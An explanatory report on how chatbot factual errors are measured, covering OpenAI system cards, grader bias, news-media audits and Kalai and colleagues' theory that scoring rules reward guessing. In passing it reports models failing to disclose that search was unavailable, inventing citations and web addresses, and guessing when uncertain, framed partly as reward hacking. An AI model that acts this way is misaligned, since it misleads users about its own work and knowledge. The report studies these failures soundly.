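| Model | Claims with any error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error, as reported |
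|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | about 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | about 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 5.9 | about 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | about 66% | 20.6% |

*The fourth column follows from the second and third by the formula, treating every response as having the average number of claims.*

Clustering can explain only some of the large gap between the last two columns, because the reported rate also leaves out responses whose only errors were minor. The published figures don't show how much each effect contributes, but they do put limits on the share of GPT-5 thinking's responses that contained any error. It was at least 4.8%, the proportion with a major error, and at most about 34%, since there were only 34 wrong claims for every 100 responses. The chance of finding any mistake in an answer could therefore be several times higher than 4.8%.

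### How reliable are the graders?

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow and expensive, so these tests use models to do it. A SimpleQA grader mostly has to check whether a short answer matches the one in an answer key. OpenAI's grader for conversations had to identify the factual claims, search the web for evidence and judge how serious each error was, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

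To test this grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on whether a claim was factually correct 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. That is plausible, because checking obscure claims is tedious and people miss things. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had settled the disagreements.

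The claims that people checked probably had a much higher share of errors than GPT-5 thinking's usual output. The grader and the human checkers disagreed on 25% of those claims, and they can disagree about a claim only if one of them marks it as wrong. If the grader had marked 4.5% of the claims as wrong and the people had marked fewer, they would have disagreed on less than 9%. The 75% agreement rate does not mean that a quarter of the grader's verdicts were wrong, or that the 4.5% could be off by 25 points.

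Even a good grader can distort a low rate. If it catches a share *s* of the real errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct claims, the rate it reports is:

reported rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

As models improve, a grader's false alarms make up a growing share of the errors it reports. Suppose a grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct claims. If a model gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong, the grader flags 18 real errors and about 29 correct claims, so it reports an error rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. If a model gets 100 in 1,000 wrong, the grader reports 11.7%. The better model makes a fifth as many errors, but its reported rate is two fifths as high. A grader good enough to measure o3 may therefore be too crude for a model released a year later. Graders can also miss errors, for example when the web page they consult repeats the model's falsehood.

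Bias is another risk when a company's models grade each other. For the long factual answers, OpenAI had o3 list the claims and check them in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. It graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's. Any bias towards its own answers would have made GPT-5's lead look smaller, so it cannot explain that lead. Errors that both models tend to miss are harder to rule out, and would have lowered both measured error rates.

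### Conversations in which users had found an error

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports tests on harder cases, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones.

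OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the test in September. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was clearest when the model had little time to reason. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also beat their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI warned that it expected error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use, and that they should not be read as rates for ChatGPT as a whole. It used the test again for its October releases, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

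Testing a model on old failures can exaggerate progress, though it is a sensible way to find out whether developers have fixed them. Suppose two models each get 5 in 100 everyday questions wrong, but not the same 5. On a test of only the questions the older model got wrong, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 100%, though they are equally reliable. Chance can also exaggerate progress, because a model's answers vary between attempts and even the older model would probably get some of its failures right on a second try. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is less prone to this problem if most of the flagged conversations came from models older than both.

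Users can also flag only the errors they notice. The test is therefore likely to include a wrong total that a user can check by adding the figures, but it may miss an invented detail about an unfamiliar court case. It could show a large improvement in errors that users were already catching and reveal much less about the ones they believed.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported broader results for the versions of GPT-5.6 that were about to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The company used the flagged conversations, prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

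These results are not comparable with the 2025 figures, because OpenAI counted a response as wrong if it contained any factual error, whereas the 4.8% for GPT-5 thinking covered only major errors. Even the fact-heavy prompts leave out much of what people use ChatGPT for, and the company cautions that none of the three sets reflects the average user's experience. The 60% is also a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

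The July report did include an experiment closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations from users who allow it to use their data, replaced GPT-5.5's last response with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a model label the results for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. OpenAI played down an increase in fabrication because the overall rate was very low and the labelling model was known to be less precise for that category. This is the false-alarm problem again, since false alarms can outnumber real cases when those are rare. The experiment also looked for misbehaviour rather than every factual error, so it does not update the 4.5% figure.

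Results with browsing on depend on the search tool working. OpenAI tested models on tasks that would normally need a search, but with the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention in its final answer that search was unavailable 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

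## Audits of chatbots by journalists and fact-checkers

Much of what the public hears about chatbots' errors comes from journalists and fact-checkers who run their own tests. The two best-known figures are from 2025. In one study, AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, and in the other, 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had a significant issue. Neither figure measures the share of chatbots' statements that are false.

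### Tracing a passage to its source

The 60% comes from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025. Researchers took ten random articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each article by hand. In February, they gave each of the 200 excerpts to eight tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3) and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran each of the 1,600 queries once.

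The researchers graded the responses by hand on whether the article, publisher and web address were right. They labelled a response "partially incorrect" if it got some of these details right and others wrong, and gave refusals a separate label. Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. These percentages are shares of all queries, including those the tool declined to answer.

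Grok 3's 94% error rate covers more than one kind of failure. Over 200 queries, it gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and it often invented a web address even when it had identified the right article. It was therefore better at identifying which newspaper had run a story than the 94% suggests, but not at leading readers to the story itself.

Most of the tools rarely declined to answer when they could not find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined. Copilot was the exception and declined more queries than it answered. Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

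Some publishers did not permit the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to access their sites. Perplexity Pro, for example, should not have had access to 90 of the 200 articles. In such cases, the researchers expected the tools to decline to answer. Blocking can't explain all the failures, because Copilot declined more often than any other tool even though no publisher in the study blocked it.

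The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. This shows that the task was possible, but it also made Google search certain to succeed on every excerpt. Choosing only excerpts that Perplexity had found would have favored Perplexity in the same way.

CJR acknowledges that the test may not reflect typical use, that a second run would probably produce different responses, and that the findings do not extend to all models or news organizations. Chance variation across 1,600 responses would move the overall figure by only two or three percentage points, but it matters more for individual publishers. ChatGPT identified one of the ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, and might easily have identified two or three in another run.

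### What the 45% contains

The European Broadcasting Union ran the other study with the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, and the researchers did not select them for difficulty. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

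The journalists checked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had attributed to the broadcaster opinions that its reporting did not contain. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant that the mistakes could materially mislead a reader. The 45% figure covers answers with a significant issue on at least one point. Including lesser issues raises it to 81%.

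Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of answers, accuracy issues (including inaccurate quotations) 20%, context issues 14%, and problems separating opinion from fact 6%. These shares add up to more than the 45% with any significant issue because one answer could have several. At least 25% of all answers, more than half of that 45%, had other significant issues but no significant inaccuracy.

One assistant accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The EBU's appendix gives the number of answers with each rating, so it is possible to compare the assistants on factual accuracy alone, without quotations:

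| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

*The last column follows from the counts in the appendix.*

Gemini did worst of the four assistants on the headline measure, and without it the overall figure of 45% would have been about 34%. It did best on factual accuracy but worse than average on quotations. Of its answers that contained a quotation, 20% had a significant problem with one, compared with 12% for the four assistants together.

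The wording of the prompts may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. Gemini often claimed to draw on the broadcaster but linked to another organization's page or to nothing. Journalists found sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of its answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU thinks the instruction may have led to these claims. The instruction does less to explain why 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which left readers no easy way to check them. Even the journalists sometimes needed hours to check a single response.

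The overall figure also depended on the choice of questions, and more questions like the one about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup would have lowered it. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers to that question had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories and on questions that mixed fact with opinion, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

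The ratings may understate or overstate the assistants' errors. Each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue its journalists had flagged, which should have removed unfounded complaints but would not have caught errors the journalists missed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI. The journalists could not favour one assistant because the names were hidden, but they could still have been strict with all four. The EBU accepts that all media organizations occasionally make such errors, but the study has no human baseline, since nobody rated a sample of the broadcasters' own articles on the same scale.

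### Whether the assistants have improved

The BBC's smaller study of the same assistants in December 2024 allows a rough comparison with its own results in the later one. Answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a larger drop than chance variation in the answers alone would explain. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The first study used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, so the real improvement may be larger. The 51% is not comparable with the larger study's overall 45%, which includes 21 other broadcasters.

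No second international round of testing seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results. The assistants have changed since those tests. Free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, but OpenAI had moved it to a version of GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the report in October 2025.

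### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series of checks that will run over the next year. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and compared the responses by hand with answers they had prepared. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

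The audit used five criteria. Factuality means that claims are accurate and reflect the evidence, and timeliness means that they are up to date. Transparency means that the model admits uncertainty and cites good sources. Consistency means that it gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording changes. Civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, giving the same wrong answer every day would be consistent but not factual.

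The models answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic subjects. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. In a hypothetical case, a patient in Wales, where prescriptions are free, might read about the charge that applies in England. Attribution was uneven. In a handful of cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, and in one of these a model failed to give a coherent answer at all. The headline of Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026), which reports that five models were tested, is much harsher than these findings support.

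Asking a model the same question daily for ten weeks can produce up to 70 answers, so Full Fact can distinguish a persistent error from an occasional one. The Tow Center could not do this with a single run. But repeating a question about voter ID does not show how a model handles pensions, so the benchmark is better evidence of how models go wrong than of how often they do.

### Claims that are still spreading

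Full Fact's other test concerns false claims already circulating online. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models shortly before publishing their article. They asked again afterwards to see whether the correction had changed the answers. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model misidentified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

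Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors cannot be converted into an error rate. The 39 are entries in its published list, 33 from before the articles appeared and 6 from after, and one entry can cover several models. For example, one entry covers four models that mistook footage of a September 2025 march for footage of one in May 2026. Counting each model separately gives nearly 70 wrong responses.

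OpenAI's response matters because about four fifths of the entries concern a picture or a video. The company said that Full Fact had used links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may not have been able to access what it was asked about. That would help to explain the errors but would not excuse them, because a model that cannot open a picture should report this instead of presenting the picture as genuine.

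OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, rather than the apps most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Two of the three were, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in nine of the 39 entries. Google also said that its website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. The retest was probably easier than the original test, because by then the chatbot could find Full Fact's own corrections online.

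The corrections helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact published its article, and in other cases models cited the charity's work. Some errors remained, however, and Grok made a new one. It stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

### What each audit counts as an error

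| Audit | What counts as an error | Question about everyday use that it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, February 2025 | A wrong article, publisher or web address | Can a chatbot find the news story that a passage comes from? |
| EBU and BBC, May and June 2025 | A significant issue with accuracy, sourcing, context or the handling of opinion | How often would a journalist seriously object to a free chatbot's answer about the news? |
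| Full Fact's benchmark, 2026 | A failing on any of five criteria, including being out of date or inconsistent | Is an answer about public rules and services current, and would it be the same tomorrow? |
| Full Fact's test of circulating claims, 2026 | A major false statement in response to a question about a claim | Can a chatbot tell whether a picture or rumour is genuine before fact-checkers have dealt with it? |

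None of the four audits measures how often current chatbots give false answers to ordinary questions. The first two are too old, and Full Fact's tests cover only claims that had already drawn fact-checkers' attention and a small set of civic questions.

Later audits use other definitions, and two from 2026 reached almost the same percentage in different ways. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research organization that studies disinformation, tested chatbots on voting in the US midterm elections. It classed 29% of responses to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Of all these responses, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were inaccurate and 6% were outdated. A further 16%, not counted in the 29%, were accurate but omitted something useful to a voter, such as a key deadline. ISD considered that 12% could meaningfully mislead voters, including through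 basic errors such as the wrong date for Election Day.

In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, by contrast, about 30% of responses contained at least one verifiable factual error, and a single wrong date was enough for a response to count. The comparable figure in the EBU's study is about 48%, the share of answers with any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones, rather than 20%. The difference between 48% and 30% doesn't show that error rates fell, because the two studies used different questions, assistants and graders. Forum AI used AI judges, which matched the consensus of its human experts 86% of the time.

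In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots gave wrong answers to 35% of its prompts about false claims in the news. The chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31% of the time a year earlier. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard and NPR, the US public radio network, that included search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who switched from chatbots to a search engine because of the 35% figure might therefore have seen more of this propaganda.

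The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked participants to research political issues with either a chatbot or ordinary internet search, and measured how their beliefs changed. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, to the same extent in both groups. AISI tested only a few models in short sessions, in one country and during one election, so the result may not hold for breaking news, which produced many of the 39 errors Full Fact found.

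## Why models guess when they do not know

In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified two thirds of the articles and never declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, proposed an explanation for such errors in a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version in April 2026. They argue that models lack some facts because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and guess anyway because of how developers test and reward them afterwards.

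### Writing valid text is harder than recognizing it

Someone who wrote only true sentences could also recognize true ones, by asking whether they might have written a given sentence. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random, and the task is to tell them apart. A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If there are *E* possible errors, the model's answer is "valid" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/*E*, and "error" otherwise.

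The theorem links a model's mistakes on this test to the errors in the text it writes:

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. If we ignore these two corrections, which are often small, the model generates errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

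The proof relies on a model's probabilities adding up to 1. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the cutoff, it will sometimes write that statement. If it gives true statements too little probability, the rest goes to other statements, and most of the plausible ones are false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so every date counts as an error. This misclassifies the true half of the test, for a misclassification rate of 50%. Doubling that rate and subtracting *V*/*E* (1/364) and *δ* (zero in this case) gives 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

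The *V*/*E* correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A true-or-false question has one of each, so *V*/*E* is 1 and the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

The other correction, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of the training text those statements make up. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if her average forecast is a 30% chance of rain in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model gave these statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to improve its predictions.

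The theorem would be false without *δ*, because some models, such as one that always responds "I don't know", never make errors. That model predicts very poorly on text in which people usually state the date, so its *δ* is close to 1, which cancels the rest of the formula.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. To estimate how many are missing from that text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird will be a species she has not yet seen is about 20%. If she has seen many species only once, there are probably many others she has not seen at all.

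The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern birthdays that appear there only once, then about 20% of similar future questions will concern birthdays the text never mentioned. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, will usually give a date for these people too, and the date will nearly always be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

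The model may have memorized the facts that appear only once, so it does not necessarily get them wrong. Their number is used only to estimate how many other facts the model never saw. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people once each, 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The expected error rate is still about 20%, because most questions will be about Einstein.

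The exact theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, which is large unless there is a lot of data. For a well-calibrated model and a 20% share, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million birthday statements, but about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than 20%, so with large amounts of text, 20% is close to the lowest rate such a model can achieve.

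Capital cities are much easier. There are only about 200 countries, and a large training text names most of their capitals many times, so hardly any of these facts appear just once. With spelling, a model can also apply regular patterns to words it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues compare the difference to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled photographs, but no number of photographs would teach it to work out a pet's birthday.

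Models also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. This is partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make mistakes on unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

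### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers can train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. Training after pretraining already reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests discourage further progress, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Under that rule, a guess with a probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. On average, a model that guessed at 3,650 unknown birthdays would score ten points more than one that declined them all, and would give 3,640 false answers. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, since a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing.

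Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software faults. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. The sample is small, but it includes some of the tests that developers quoted most often at the time.

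The incentive to guess is stronger for some questions than for others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which found the same lack of credit in four older benchmarks, points out that a blind guess gains something on a multiple-choice test, but guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some relevant information. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while a blind guess at the title of someone's dissertation earns practically nothing. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each invented a different one. The scoring rule did not discourage these guesses, but it barely rewarded them either.

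A model can guess much more often and gain little accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, the test of short, deliberately hard questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5 thinking mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead and omit its 49 additional false answers per 100 questions.

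### How sure a model should be before it answers

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is:

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

The model should answer only if this is above zero. Rearranging gives *q*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the threshold *t* is:

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

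With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At exactly 75%, three of every four answers would be right, and the three points they earn would cancel the three lost on the wrong one. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Partial credit for abstaining has a similar effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.3 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 30% likely to be right.

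Applying different penalties to the SimpleQA results reverses the order of the two models:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

*The last two columns give points per 100 questions, calculated from the published results.*

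Even a penalty of 0.05 would put GPT-5 thinking mini ahead. But with a penalty of 1 or more, both models score lower than a model that declines every question. GPT-5 thinking mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so it still guessed too often for every penalty in the table except zero.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to both models, because they answered without knowing that wrong answers would be penalised. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty and the threshold in the instructions for each question, as some examinations have done for people. India's JEE, an entrance examination for engineering colleges, deducts marks for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

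Stating the penalty also makes it less important to choose the right one. Developers are unlikely to agree on a single figure, since the harm of a wrong answer varies. If the penalty is secret, its size determines whether a cautious model scores better than one that guesses more. If it is in the instructions, a single model could adjust its caution to each penalty and score best under all of them. Testers could check this by repeating the same questions with heavier penalties and seeing whether the model answers fewer of them and makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass.

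They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, rather than in separate hallucination tests that developers can ignore. Progress has been modest. In Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, for example, the hallucination rate determines only about 5% of a model's score.

### Evidence that rewards change behaviour

A benchmark can affect a model only through the model's developers, who may train it with rewards similar to the benchmark's scoring or release whichever version scores best. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They support their account of the incentive with a mathematical argument and a survey of scoring rules, but neither shows how much of a commercial chatbot's guessing comes from its developer pursuing high scores.

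A model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names both causes without separating them experimentally. The paper's experiment is designed to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to supply the facts in both cases, but the honest response differs.

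Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that earn high rewards. The study added a reward for "I don't know" and varied its size. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between accuracy and errors, as expected from the threshold argument.

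Training that never rewards abstention may also increase hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a result by Yin, who linked reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to hallucinations in the use of software tools. The training rewarded only responses that contained the right number, so it never rewarded abstaining. The paper attributes the hallucinations to this scoring. That interpretation is reasonable, but training on mathematics also changes a model in other ways. The experiment with abstention rewards is stronger evidence because it varied the reward itself.

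Together, these results make it likely that rewards influence how often a model guesses. The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is unknown because outsiders rarely see the rewards that companies use.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the version for questions and answers also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in the training text. Both assumptions are unrealistic and favour the model, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the theorem's minimum.

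The result on facts that appear once depends on the more restrictive assumption that each fact is random and unrelated to every other. This is nearly true of birthdays but much less true of birthplaces, because a model can often infer a person's country of birth from their name and the language they write in. A model could therefore make fewer errors on partly predictable facts than the share of facts that appear once suggests.

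The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a fact as any statement in the collection of possible statements from which the training text came. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version divides statements into valid ones and errors, and adds questions and abstentions. But it still treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout, and it cannot account for misunderstandings, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user meant to ask about landlines.

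This does not establish an error rate for ChatGPT, because the 20% figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the minimum applies to base models, before the training that turns them into chatbots.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some writers conclude that hallucination can never be eliminated. The blog post *What are AI hallucinations?* (2026) says the theory shows that hallucination is partly "a statistical inevitability", since even perfect training data would leave some errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which scoring incentives then increase. Kalai and Vempala may have encouraged this view themselves with the title of their earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

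The claim in that title applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which pretraining pushes towards calibration. Later training can move a model away from calibration, and a model that abstains makes no false claim. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

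The example refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but few people would want to use the program. A chatbot is useful largely because it can respond to questions nobody prepared it for. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work proving that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The practical question is therefore how much usefulness a developer must give up for each reduction in errors.

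Abstention also depends on how well the model judges its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that this can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out which questions it can answer. They add that judging confidence well takes much less computation than being accurate. But even a model that judges its confidence perfectly will make some errors at any threshold below 100%. If the threshold is 75%, the model will answer every question on which it is 80% sure and get about a fifth of them wrong.

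Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the kind of model. A developer can lower the error rate by accepting a model that says "I don't know" more often, but a chatbot that answers a wide range of questions will probably always make some errors.

### The commercial cost of "I don't know"

Companies may not want their models to admit uncertainty more often. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* reports that OpenAI has proposed that models assess their confidence before answering. The researcher Wei Xing objects that a chatbot might then begin about a third of its responses with "I don't know", and that users would probably abandon it. Erik Velldal, a Norwegian language technology researcher, partly disagrees. He thinks people want clear answers but not wrong ones, though he also warns against making models too cautious.

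The share of questions a model declines depends on the questions and the threshold, so the figure of a third is not a forecast. GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52% of SimpleQA's questions, which were chosen to be hard. In OpenAI's tests on everyday conversations, 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's responses contained a major error, so a model that could identify exactly those responses would need to withhold fewer than one in twenty.

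No model can identify its wrong answers exactly, so to avoid giving them it would also have to withhold some right ones. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to its answers to 90 questions and 60% to its answers to another 10, and that these confidence levels are accurate. If it answers everything, it will make about five errors. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, it will decline the 10 uncertain questions and make about one error. The user avoids about four wrong answers but loses about six right ones.

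A model can also express doubt without flatly refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail and asking the user a question. If a model could place Adam Kalai's birthday in autumn but couldn't give the exact date, it could answer "sometime in autumn". A chatbot with web search could look for the date. A company may lose fewer customers with these responses than with "I don't know".

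Some developers have released models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that are cautious in tests, but this doesn't show that customers prefer them. Competition could still favour guessing, because users notice immediately when a chatbot declines to answer but may never discover that a confident answer was false. If a company trains its models on users' immediate ratings, it may reward guesses even if every public benchmark penalizes them.

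## Why the errors of more capable models can be harder to notice

Critics of newer models make two different claims: that the models make more errors than older ones, and that people are less likely to catch the errors they make. Either can be true without the other. A model could make half as many errors as its predecessor and still leave its users believing more false statements, if they are much less likely to notice its errors.

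### OpenAI's PersonQA results

The best-known evidence that a better model can make more errors comes from OpenAI's report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the earlier model o1, although o3 also had the higher accuracy.

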